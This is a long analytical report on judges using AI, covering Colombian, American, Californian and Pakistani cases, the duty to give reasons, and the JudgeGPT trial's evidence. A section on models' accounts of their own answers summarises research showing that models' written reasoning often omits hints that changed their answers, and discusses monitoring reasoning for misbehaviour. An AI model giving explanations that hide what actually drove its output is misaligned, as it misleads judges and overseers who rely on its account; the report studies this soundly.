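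His account is still believable. The municipal judge had already reached the same result, the insurer offered nothing new on appeal, and a judge who wanted to hide ChatGPT's influence is unlikely to have printed its answers. A more cautious judge might leave the answers out, and readers would then have no reason to ask whether ChatGPT had influenced the ruling.

Courts could get better evidence if judges used a system that the court ran. Its log would show when a judge asked each question, and she could file a dated note of her provisional result before opening the system. Together, these records would prove that she wrote down a result first, but not that she had thought about it or that she hadn't asked a chatbot on her phone beforehand.

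Even if a judge certainly decided before consulting a model, that order protects her decision more than her reasons. It prevents anchoring, because she formed her view before seeing the model's answer. But writing out her reasons would test them, and if she leaves the writing to a model, she skips that test and will get a fluent justification whether or not a good one exists.

Judges in the Chinese city of Shenzhen appear to work this way regularly. Carnat's *Automation as Delegation of Power* cites a 2024 study by Liu and Li that found a stable pattern in which the judge makes an initial decision, a language model generates the reasoning for it, and the judge revises that reasoning to make the final judgment. Revising gives the judge a chance to notice a bad argument, but people are less likely to notice one when it supports a conclusion they have already reached.

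Padilla's questions had the same weakness. He asked whether the fees were a barrier to care after he had already decided that they were. He never asked ChatGPT to develop the insurer's best point, that autism does not always amount to a disability. A judge who consults AI after deciding would learn more by asking what is wrong with her decision. But she would have to be willing to change it, so her first decision would be only provisional and the software might still affect the result.

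### Is assistance safer than delegation?

The Corte Constitucional and the EU AI Act both treat AI as safer when it assists a judge than when it replaces her. Some critics of human oversight think the opposite may be true. They cite research on pilots, drivers and doctors suggesting that the longer people monitor a machine, the worse they get at noticing its occasional errors, especially if they have other work to do. People also tend to assume that a machine thinks as they do, so they look for mistakes in the wrong places, and they lose skills they no longer practise. After some years of reviewing AI drafts, a judge might make very few of the decisions that everyone believes she makes.

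That would make assistance as risky as delegation, but not riskier. The critics add Ben Green's point that human oversight can legitimise bad tools. A government that wanted software to decide benefit appeals alone would need a law permitting it, and would probably have to show the software was reliable. If a judge signs each ruling, the government may feel able to skip both steps.

This seems to be the better of the two arguments. Judges often ignored the risk scores they were given, so deference is not inevitable, but even a judge's alertness does not justify buying untested software.

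The critics would have courts break judging down into small tasks and give each one entirely to software or entirely to the judge. Software could transcribe hearings, organise files or remove names from published rulings if it had passed a test for that particular task. When a model answers a legal question about the case or drafts the ruling, its contribution is too intertwined with the judge's to separate. The court would then have to choose openly between the judge and the machine, even if that meant banning AI from the task. Padilla's use of ChatGPT falls into this second group.

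The uses that the Corte Constitucional allows fit this scheme fairly well, except that it also permits summaries if someone reviews them afterwards, which is the kind of shared work the critics distrust. American judges who use AI have set their own limits. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, the federal magistrate judge Allison Goddard uses it to search case records, and Judge Xavier Rodriguez has it summarise testimony and draft questions for hearings. Neither uses it for matters that need more discretion, such as bail or custody.

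### Emilio's case in five steps

It is easier to see whether tasks can be separated this cleanly by imagining that a judge had used AI at every stage of Emilio's case, starting with a summary of the file.

Blanca had explained that she could sometimes take Emilio to therapy on foot, but that he often refused to walk because of his condition. If the summary includes only the first part, her claim for transport looks weak, and the judge has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

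The judge then has to find the facts, including whether Blanca could afford the costs. Software can look the family up in the government's register of poor households, and anyone can check the entry. When the Corte Constitucional looked, it found the family listed in extreme poverty, a worse category than Blanca had reported. But no register shows how often Emilio refuses to walk, so the judge must decide whether she believes his mother. If a model rates the mother's statement as unconvincing and the judge simply accepts that rating, the model has made the decision for her.

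The judge must next interpret the law and decide whether the exemption for disabled people covers a child with autism. A model can find the provisions and earlier cases for her to read. If it also generates an answer that the exemption applies, and she accepts that answer without reading those sources, the model's answer settles the main legal issue in the appeal.

Keeping the outcome in human hands is harder than it may look, because the judge must do more than uphold or reverse the earlier ruling. Her order has to fit the child's needs. Two human judges granted transport to therapy but left out trips to specialists and diagnostic tests, a gap the Corte Constitucional noticed. If a model had proposed simply upholding the ruling, the gap would have been easier to miss.

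When a judge uses a model to draft her decision, it supplies only the wording if she gives it her findings, her reading of the law and her order. If she tells it only to uphold the ruling, the model also supplies her reasons.

Judgment can therefore pass to the tool at any of the five steps, and the parties are least likely to notice when this happens in the summary. The insurer can see a mistaken interpretation in the ruling and attack it on appeal, but an omission from the summary doesn't appear there. The Corte Constitucional was probably too lenient in grouping summaries with clerical tasks, even with review, because a reviewer who reads only the summary can't see what it lacks. In a case as small as Emilio's, the judge can read the file herself. In a large one, she could let both sides correct the summary before she relies on it, as they can object to a magistrate judge's report.

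### California's ban on delegation

California has tried to define by statute how far arbitrators and lawyers may rely on AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) reports that an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties to a contract use instead of a court, "shall not delegate any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. Lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to AI and must personally verify every citation they file in court.

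California's enacted ban on delegating decisions to AI covers arbitrators but not judges, although the R Street Institute described the version that the state senate passed in January 2026 as barring judges from doing so. According to Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law* (2026), the final text only tells the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, to revisit its standard on AI. It sets no deadline and does not say what should change. The statute therefore restricts arbitrators, who mostly settle private disputes, but adds almost no new requirements for judges, who review the government. Legislators may have hesitated to tell another branch how to do its work. That would be a respectable reason, but it leaves the courts to set the more important limit themselves.

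Read literally, "any part" goes further than the Colombian rule. An arbitrator who lets a model pick out the important exhibits has arguably delegated part of the decision. But WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) points out that the law does not settle where permissible assistance ends and delegation begins. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) noted that an earlier version specified no penalties for arbitrators. The most likely remedy is for the losing side to ask a court to cancel the award. This has worked at least once. Mayer Brown also reports that Quebec's Superior Court annulled an award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated decision-making authority to AI.

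### A gamer's case against his arbitrator

John LaPaglia tried the same thing in a California federal court in 2025. He had lost an arbitration in which he claimed that Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, used a monopoly to overcharge him. His *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (LaPaglia, 2025) alleged, among other things, that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

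His evidence was circumstantial. The hearing took ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. The arbitrator issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, with Christmas and New Year in between, on the day he was due to leave for the Galapagos. During a break, the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article about an aviation club. The award also contained claims that nobody had raised at the hearing, such as one about the success of horror elements on the gaming platform Roblox. When a law clerk showed ChatGPT that passage, it replied that AI had probably written it.

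LaPaglia argued that his contract with Valve entitled him to a decision by a human because it promised a neutral arbitrator, a written decision and a statement of reasons. He compared his case to one in which an unqualified impostor had sat on an arbitration panel. The court in that case cancelled the award because nobody could determine how much the impostor had influenced the other arbitrators. The comparison is good because nobody can measure a model's influence on an arbitrator either, but the parties in that case at least knew that the impostor had taken part.

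Valve answered that LaPaglia's only purported evidence was ChatGPT's opinion of one paragraph. It added that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for citing cases that AI had invented. In December 2025 Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition because the sum at stake did not exceed the $75,000 that federal courts require in such a case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) notes that she did not address whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether he was allowed to.

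ChatGPT's opinion of the passage is worth very little. The other evidence is suggestive, but an arbitrator hurrying to catch a plane could have written the same award himself and added facts about video games from memory. California's new law would not have helped LaPaglia much, because its rule on outside information applies only if AI generated the information, and he would still have had to prove that. His stronger complaint was that the award relied on facts he had never had a chance to answer. A rule against all undisclosed outside facts would have let him make that complaint from the text of the award, whether a person or AI had written it.

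## Two US court orders withdrawn for AI errors, and the duty to give reasons

LaPaglia could not prove that AI had written any of the award against him. But in two federal cases from the summer of 2025, both judges eventually admitted that their staff had used AI, as Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors in US court rulings* (2025) reported.

### The New Jersey opinion and the Mississippi order

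Investors in CorMedix, which was seeking approval for a treatment for catheter infections, claimed that its directors and officers had misled them. On 30 June Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss the suit. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about errors in his opinion, which Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later listed in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, and it quoted passages that did not appear in the decisions it cited. Its worst error was to report that other judges had refused to dismiss suits they had in fact dismissed, because this turned precedents that helped the defendants into precedents against them.

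Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In late August he issued a corrected one and again refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. The lawyers' letter had not mentioned AI.

In the Mississippi case, Judge Henry Wingate checked the state government on 20 July by issuing a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency injunction, against a state law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the order's errors. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted state law, made claims that the record did not support, and referred to four people who had no part in the case. The state attorney general's lawyers noticed and asked for a correction.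 Wingate replaced the order with a version that carried the original date, removed the first one from the public docket, and called the mistakes "clerical".

### What the judges told the Senate

Grassley wrote to both judges on 6 October, and they answered about two weeks later. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers already banned this, but he had announced the ban only orally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. According to the judges, both orders were early drafts that somebody had put on the docket before the usual review.

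Neither judge said whether he had read the draft or had decided the case before his staff wrote it. Under the 1936 *Morgan* ruling, that is what matters most. If Wingate had already decided to block the law and knew his reasons, a clerk had written up his decision badly. Otherwise, the order restrained a state government before any judge had considered whether it should be restrained.

Wingate defended the word "clerical" by distinguishing a failure to confirm information from an error in the core legal reasoning. That distinction is sound for a misspelled name but works poorly for an order against a statute, because a judge has to know what a law says before deciding whether it is likely to be unconstitutional.

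Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft before it reaches him, and his staff attach a printout of each cited case. Neals put his ban in writing and tightened his own review. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reported that other judges and law professors thought courts had more to gain from embracing the technology. A ban in chambers doesn't keep out errors from outside. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) covered a conference where Judge Yvonne Campos said that a California appeal court had reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking the parties' citations. Printing and reading the cited cases would help with errors from either source.

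The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* reproduces a Senate speech in which Grassley pointed out that both sets of errors came to light because the parties had good lawyers. He feared that nobody might ever have known if the same thing had happened to a poor litigant or one without a lawyer. He is probably right, so the two known cases are weak evidence of how many there are. He also warned that Congress would step in if the courts did not fix the problem. That is a legitimate use of legislative oversight, but a judge who has just blocked a politically charged law may find it hard to separate a senator's interest in her drafting tools from his interest in her ruling.

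### The federal guidance and the judges' own habits

The judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all federal judges and their staff on 31 July 2025, after the errors in both orders. It did not publish the document, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised it for Grassley. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases, and urges extreme caution with novel legal questions. Under the guidance, users should independently verify everything AI produces and remain accountable for it. It recommends only that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

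More guidance may follow. The 24-member task force behind the existing guidance has made 30 recommendations, and its head, Judge Sidney Thomas, expects further work within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Formal rules look less likely. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported in November that officials were slowly moving towards shelving their rulemaking project, partly because nobody could agree on a definition of AI. Some individual courts have custom tools and training, while others have unwritten policies that amount to "don't ask, don't tell", as Sawicki (2026) puts it in *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*. Judges in England and Wales are more open, at least about general practice. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position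 Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* tells the public how they use AI and under what safeguards.

The best figures on AI use by American federal judges come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from Northwestern University. In December 2025 the researchers emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges, drawn from four types of court in proportion to their size. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool for work, and 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. Legal research was by far the most common use, at 30 percent. Only two judges reported drafting court documents with AI, while five used it to inform decisions and two ticked "make decisions".

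Nearly four in five judges did not reply, and Jaitley and colleagues warn that those who did may differ from the rest. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to answer, and those who use it quietly may have been less willing. The share of the sample that had ever used AI would be 14 percent if none of the 390 judges who did not reply had used it, and 91 percent if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't show where between them the true share lies. Only six appeal judges took part, too few to conclude anything about their courts.

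Some respondents also seem unsure what counts as using AI. Fifteen judges reported using one of the listed tools, then ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Others did not know whether their staff used it. About a quarter had no official policy for their chambers, a third permitted AI, and a fifth formally banned it. Neals's intern used AI even though Neals had banned it.

### What reasons are for

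The corrected CorMedix opinion reached the same result as the first, so one could argue that the mistakes only made the defendants write a letter and wait two months. Whether that is right depends on what purpose a court's reasons are supposed to serve.

In Europe, the duty to give reasons comes from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. The article does not mention reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights has long read the duty into it. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a tenant facing eviction had argued that his landlord sued too late. A Spanish appeal court ordered him out without mentioning the argument. The European Court found a violation because it could not tell whether the Spanish court had rejected the argument or overlooked it. A court need not answer everything the parties raise, but it must address arguments that could decide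 the case. How much it must write varies, and sometimes it may just adopt the lower court's reasoning.

American law has no single equivalent, though some rules impose a similar duty in particular situations. Federal judges must give their reasons when they issue an injunction or a restraining order, so both law and custom required Wingate to give Mississippi an explanation.

Hendrickx (2024), in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation*, identifies three goals of the duty to give reasons, which are legitimacy, transparency and accountability. Reasons support a judge's legitimacy by showing that she decided on law rather than preference, which matters more if she is unelected. They make the decision transparent, so the losing side can decide whether to appeal. Having to publish her reasons also makes her accountable, because it is harder to rule on a whim. A false precedent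 damages all three. The CorMedix defendants, for example, could not have planned an appeal around cases whose outcomes the opinion had reported backwards.

However, the European duty is mostly formal. It requires courts to answer the decisive arguments, usually without any check on whether the answers are right. That made sense when an unanswered argument was a good sign that the judge had not considered it, as in the Spanish case. With a language model, a tired judge who would once have skipped the tenant's point can reject it fluently without thinking about it and still comply with Article 6.

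The text alone is not enough, then, and the philosophy of language suggests what may be missing. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad takes from the philosopher Robert Brandom the idea that giving a reason is a commitment. Anyone who gives a reason can be challenged with an incompatible claim, and must then repair the reason or withdraw it. Muhammad asks whether a model that explains itself is making such a commitment or only producing text that looks like a reason. Neals withdrew his flawed first opinion and replaced it with one he was prepared to defend. ChatGPT had no ruling to withdraw, and no one could hold it to what it wrote in a later case.

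### Reasons that arrive after the decision

The US Supreme Court has dealt with reasons given after a decision mainly in cases about agencies. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had barred a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It relied on earlier court decisions that, in the justices' view, did not support the bar. Its lawyers offered better grounds in court, but the justices refused to consider them because the commission had not acted on them, and sent the case back. The commission reached the same result for new reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947.

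The sequence resembles the one in CorMedix, where a decision relied on faulty precedents and a second decision reached the same result. The decision is made again because the body with the power to choose must make the choice itself, on grounds it will stand behind. Neither its lawyers nor the reviewing court can choose for it.

Oddly, the law is less strict with judges. The 1943 ruling kept the old rule that an appeal court should affirm a trial judge's correct result even if she gave a wrong reason for it. This is sensible for a pure question of law, because the appeal court can answer the question itself without sending the case back. The rule is harder to justify where the trial judge had a real choice to make, such as whether an emergency justified a restraining order.

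*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) went further than *Chenery* by rejecting a reason that the official had given on time but that wasn't his real one. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help the Justice Department enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question well before then, and that his department had looked for another agency to request it. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the evidence could have supported the question but sent the decision back, writing that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise."

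Language models make contrived reasons much easier to produce. An official who has chosen a policy for political reasons can ask for the strongest lawful justification and have a tidy one in a minute. But he may also leave better evidence of his motive. The challengers in the census case relied on emails and drafts after the Supreme Court had stopped them from questioning Ross. A saved prompt in which an official asks for a legal pretext would be at least as revealing as those emails, which is a good reason to make agencies keep their prompts.

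A judge who asks a model to justify the result she has chosen is not necessarily doing what Ross did. She may find an argument in the draft that is better than her own and be persuaded by it, and then she can honestly give it as her reason. One test is what she would do if the argument turned out to be wrong. If she would reconsider the result, the argument is at least part of her reason for it. If she would ask the model for another argument, it isn't, and Roberts's objection applies to her too.

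### Does writing discipline thinking?

Judges sometimes report that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they start to justify the result they had in mind, find that the argument fails, and change the result. These reports are the best support for Bridget Dooling's warning that skipping the writing makes it easy to skip the thinking. But they come from people who are proud of their writing, and nobody counts the wrong opinions that judges wrote without difficulty.

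Law clerks draft many federal opinions, and courts accept this, so a rule that judges must compose the text themselves would be too strict. When a clerk writes the draft, someone in chambers has tried to build the argument and can tell the judge if it failed. A model seldom reports such a failure unless the judge asks, so this test can be lost even when she edits the draft carefully.

Experiments outside the courts suggest that working from a machine's text can affect the writer as well. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and these writers leaned towards that side in both their text and a survey afterwards. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues found that most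 people who had written an essay with ChatGPT could not quote a sentence from it shortly afterwards, while most who wrote unaided could. The second study was small, and neither involved judges, who have more practice and more at stake. But a judge who can't recall her own argument will struggle to notice when a later ruling contradicts it.

Editing can be a real test if the editor has something to compare the draft with. One judge in the Northwestern survey described a clerk who wrote a memo herself and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. She was well placed to notice because she had just done the research. A provisional note written before the judge opens a draft would serve the same purpose, provided that it gives her main reason as well as the result. Without one, she is mostly checking whether the draft sounds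 right, and a model's drafts nearly always do. (Blind ratings of finished rulings, which the JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan used, measure the quality of the text and can't show which of these happened.)

### A model's account of its own answer

A judge who doubts a draft might ask the model to explain it, but the explanation may not give the real cause, as with the omitted exhibit 31.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, the method that schools teach and that is presumably common in its training data.

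Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25 percent of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. A judge's question can similarly hint at which way she leans, and the model may follow her lean but list only legal grounds.

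The models in these experiments are now old, and more recent results are somewhat more encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) found that reading a model's reasoning generally catches misbehaviour better than looking only at its actions and answers. The reasoning is therefore informative, but not enough to be treated as a full account. Several developers also show users only a summary of the reasoning, not the original.

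People are also unreliable when they explain their own choices. In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers tended to prefer the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings, but none of them gave the position as a reason. Volokh is right that a judge's opinion need not describe her actual thinking either.

How much this matters depends on the kind of reason. If a draft argues that a statute's second clause excludes airlines, the judge can check the argument by reading the clause, however the model arrived at it. If the draft recommends disbelieving a witness, or giving one factor more weight than another, often the only thing she could check is what led the model to that recommendation, and she can't do that if its explanation hides the real cause. Judges can safely take the first kind of argument from a model but should be much more reluctant to take the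 second.

### Should judges disclose how they used AI?

Some judges have openly said that they used AI. Hendrickx gives several examples besides Padilla's ruling in Colombia. An Indian judge asked ChatGPT about the case law on bail, a Dutch court used it to find facts needed to calculate damages, and an American appeal judge asked it for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" in a robbery case that depended on the phrase. Because these judges chose to be open, we can learn little from them about what other judges do.

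A more demanding proposal in European legal scholarship would make disclosure part of the duty to give reasons. A "pragmatic" explanation would cover how the judge used AI: which system and version she used, at what stage of the case and why, what prompts she gave it, how she checked the output, which passages came from it, and whether it changed her first view. A "technical" explanation would cover how the system works, at least in general terms such as its design, training data and known performance, and would explain the specific output where necessary.

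Existing EU law falls short of this. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them, but a developer may be able to argue that its product isn't high-risk. The Act also requires a label on AI-generated text about matters of public interest. No label is needed, however, if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, and a judge who signs a ruling will usually be able to claim both.

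The argument for the pragmatic part is that it shows the other side where to look for errors. If the Mississippi order had stated that Perplexity assembled the facts from the docket, the state's lawyers would have checked the names first. Having to write down what they verified might also make judges more careful.

The proposal would not have helped in New Jersey, because Neals could not disclose what his intern had hidden from him. Nobody can accurately report some of the items, either. A judge can list her prompts, but her account of whether the output changed her view would deserve the same caution as what Eric Loomis's judge said about the effect of Loomis's risk score. The drawbacks listed in the proposal itself include the time disclosure takes, which could use up the time AI saved, and the risk that technical detail would obscure the legal argument. In Brazil and Mexico, where the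 duty to give reasons is stricter, losing parties often appeal over the reasoning alone. Making judges explain a product may even shift responsibility from the company that built it to the judges.

These drawbacks come mainly from the technical part of a disclosure, which few judges could write and fewer litigants could use. The court system could publish that part once for each tool, with test results, and keep a log of prompts and outputs that an appeal court could open for good cause. The judge's own disclosure could then be two or three sentences on what the tool did and what she checked. Grassley praised a New York federal judge who requires lawyers to disclose any AI use and certify that they personally reviewed the filing, and he urged judges to hold themselves to the same standard.

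### Reasons an institution can defend

Disclosing the use of AI lets the parties know where a reason came from, but it doesn't supply a reason if the court has none. In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, a 2026 essay for the law blog Balkinization, Cofone argues that courts and agencies that use AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions, and that AI sometimes makes this harder.

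His example is the Dutch tax authority, which for most of the 2010s used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in claims for childcare benefits. The system gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, such as dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims, but nobody told them why the system had flagged a family. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

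Disclosing the algorithm in every letter would not have helped those officials justify an accusation. A parent who asked what she had done wrong would have learned only that a computer had selected her. Neals, by contrast, had the law and the court filings and could build an opinion from them. In Cofone's view, whether a machine wrote the first draft matters less than whether the institution can still do this when someone challenges the result. A judge who adopts a model's assessment of a witness and can point only to the model on appeal is in the same position as the Dutch officials were.

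## The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

Pakistan offers better evidence of how ordinary judges work with AI than the few cases in which a judge disclosed or admitted using it. Researchers there gave more than a thousand trial judges a chatbot called JudgeGPT and recorded what they typed. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports that districts with more of these judges closed more cases and that the quality of rulings did not appear to decline. The paper is still a draft, and the researchers built the tool they tested, though they declare no financial interest in it.

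### The tool, the training and the three groups

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and the average judge in the study decided about 115 cases a month. The researchers developed JudgeGPT with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches 128,292 court rulings and 943 statutes. When a judge types a question, the software finds the ten passages that best match the question's keywords and passes them to the model, which writes an answer with footnotes that link to them. This should reduce invented citations, although a keyword search can miss a precedent that makes the same point in different words.

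The 1,559 judges who took part came from 118 district courts and made up about half of the country's trial judges. All of them had volunteered. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and a course on using it. They attended six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, did homework with the tool, and practised checking its answers against the sources.
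- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology.
- 182 judges, the control group, took the general course and did not get JudgeGPT.

The type of training greatly affected how much judges used the tool. Forty weeks after getting access, judges who had taken the targeted course had logged in nearly 60 times and typed more than 200 prompts each. Those who had taken the general course had logged in about 20 times and typed fewer than 50.

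Judges in the control group were free to use other chatbots. In a later survey, 55 percent of them said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, more than twice the share of American federal judges who reported weekly use. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever AI the judges chose, and can't show how either compares with unaided judging.

### Where the 1,848 extra cases come from

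Pakistan's Law and Justice Commission publishes the number of cases closed each year by district, but not by judge. The researchers therefore calculated the share of each district's judges who took the targeted course in March 2024, the first of three rounds. They then checked whether closures in 2024 rose more in districts with a higher share, after adjusting for each district's usual level and the national change that year.

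They estimate that a district would close 9,239 more cases a year if its share went from zero to 100 percent. The median district's share was about 20 percent, which corresponds to 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3 percent of the 29,201 cases that a district closed in an average year.

The estimate of 9,239 has a small standard error, about 600, but there is still a reason to doubt it. The lottery decided which volunteers trained first, but not how many judges in each district volunteered, and districts with many keen judges might have closed more cases in 2024 anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences between high-share and low-share districts before the trial, which is somewhat reassuring. A more convincing analysis would compare districts where the same proportion of judges had signed up, because the remaining differences in training would then come from the lottery.

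The draft also seems to contain a data error. In its summary table, the share of trained judges has an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, but no share can exceed 1. If those values went into the calculation, a few districts could have produced most of the result, and multiplying by 0.2 would not give the effect in a typical district. An alternative version that uses the number of trained judges instead of the share also finds an increase, but with all the controls the estimate is only about two standard errors from zero.

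The size of the effect is hard to believe too. The researchers calculate that each trained judge closed about 38 more cases a month, a third more than before. But their usage records show only about ten conversations a month per account between March and August 2024, so each conversation would have had to help close almost four additional cases on average. A judge might manage this by reusing one drafted order in many similar cases, or colleagues might have copied the order. But closures across the country also jumped that year, from 3.3 million to nearly 5 million. If the jump happened to be larger where more judges had volunteered, the researchers would have attributed the difference to JudgeGPT.

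The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports in its headline that the project returned $38.50 for every dollar spent. That figure depends on the same one-third gain per judge and leaves out the wages of the people who built and maintained the tool. The direction of the result may well be right, but the 6.3 percent figure needs a corrected analysis before a court system bases its budget on it.

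### Appeals, writing and bias

If judges had closed cases carelessly, more losing parties might have appealed. In a district with a 20 percent share, the estimate is a fall of about 0.17 appeals per 1,000 closed cases, from an average of 19. The 95 percent range runs from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.02, so a large increase looks unlikely if the exposure figures are right. But the count covers only appeals to other judges within the district courts, and the High Courts' reversals won't be known for years. Losing parties also have to be able to afford an appeal and see a weakness in the ruling, so a better-written opinion might discourage appeals even if the decision was no better.

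The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions judges wrote before and after the courses. The table shows the estimated effect of JudgeGPT with targeted training, along with 95 percent ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Control group | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that a detector attributes to AI | 15% | +8.5 points | +0.3 to +16.7 |
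| Length of opinion | about 1,850 words | −104 words | −537 to +329 |
| Statutes and precedents cited | 7.4 | −2.9 | −8.9 to +3.1 |
| How often a grader preferred the later opinion | 42% | +17 points | −0.3 to +34 |
| Language biased against women (0 to 3) | 0.26 | +0.01 | −0.14 to +0.16 |
| Language biased towards Islam (0 to 3) | 0.42 | −0.03 | −0.20 to +0.14 |

The writing results come from at most 259 judges, and the estimates have wide uncertainty ranges. Mehmood and colleagues correctly conclude that there is little evidence of harm, but the sample was too small to rule harm out. The best estimate for citations is a drop of well over a third. Bias against women could have risen by more than half of its usual level without the study detecting it. The bias scores also measure only the wording of an opinion, so they would miss a judge who ruled against women more often in neutral language.

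Another language model, GPT-5 mini, graded the opinions. It compared earlier and later opinions by the same judge without being told which was which, and for trained judges it preferred the later one 59 percent of the time. Two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the pairs. They agreed with each other in 73 percent of the cases where neither called a tie, and with the model in 71 percent. The model is thus about as reliable as a second lawyer, which is respectable but still means frequent disagreement.

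How the researchers obtained the opinions is a bigger concern. In their registered plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), they expected the academy to supply random samples of judgments. Instead, the judges submitted opinions as part of their courses. Judges who had just learned to polish their writing with AI may have picked the rulings they had polished most.

The AI-detection figure is also ambiguous. The detector counts text that AI helped with, so it can't distinguish reasons the model invented from a judge's own reasons with the grammar corrected. Among judges who had JudgeGPT but only the general course, the estimated increase in AI text was 28 points, with a standard error of 16. Judges with less training may have pasted in more of the model's text, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

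### What the judges asked for

The chat logs are the most informative part of the study because they record what judges did rather than what they reported in a survey. A language model sorted the conversations by task. For the average judge, about 40 percent of conversations included an open legal question, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. About 17 percent asked for improvements to existing text, 15 percent for new text, 12 percent for statutes or precedents, and only 4 percent for summaries.

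Judges who took the targeted course asked fewer open questions and used the tool more to improve and summarise text. The lecturers had encouraged this because models' answers to general questions are more likely to contain fabrications. The shift towards improving text is good for independent judgment, since a judge who uses the tool to correct her grammar has already written her reasons. Summaries are less clearly safe because they may leave things out.

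The researchers also classified the prompts by the role the judges gave the software. Nearly 60 percent sought information, and about a fifth told JudgeGPT to carry out something the judge had already decided. Another fifth were what Mehmood and colleagues call "substantive AI delegation", in which the judge asked the model to decide, reason or write with little guidance. One judge described two brothers' dispute over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Another asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. Colombia's Constitutional Court would forbid judges to let such an answer replace their own assessment. Some of these prompts may have been homework, and the logs don't record whether the judges followed the advice.

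Training seems to have increased the share of prompts in which the judge had already settled the matter, and the researchers take this as a sign that judges kept control. But their definition of a settled matter is broad. The instructions to the classifying model give "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order." as an example of a judge who has done all the intellectual work. That judge has chosen a result, but the model has to supply the reasons, and the prompt doesn't show whether she had already worked them out herself.

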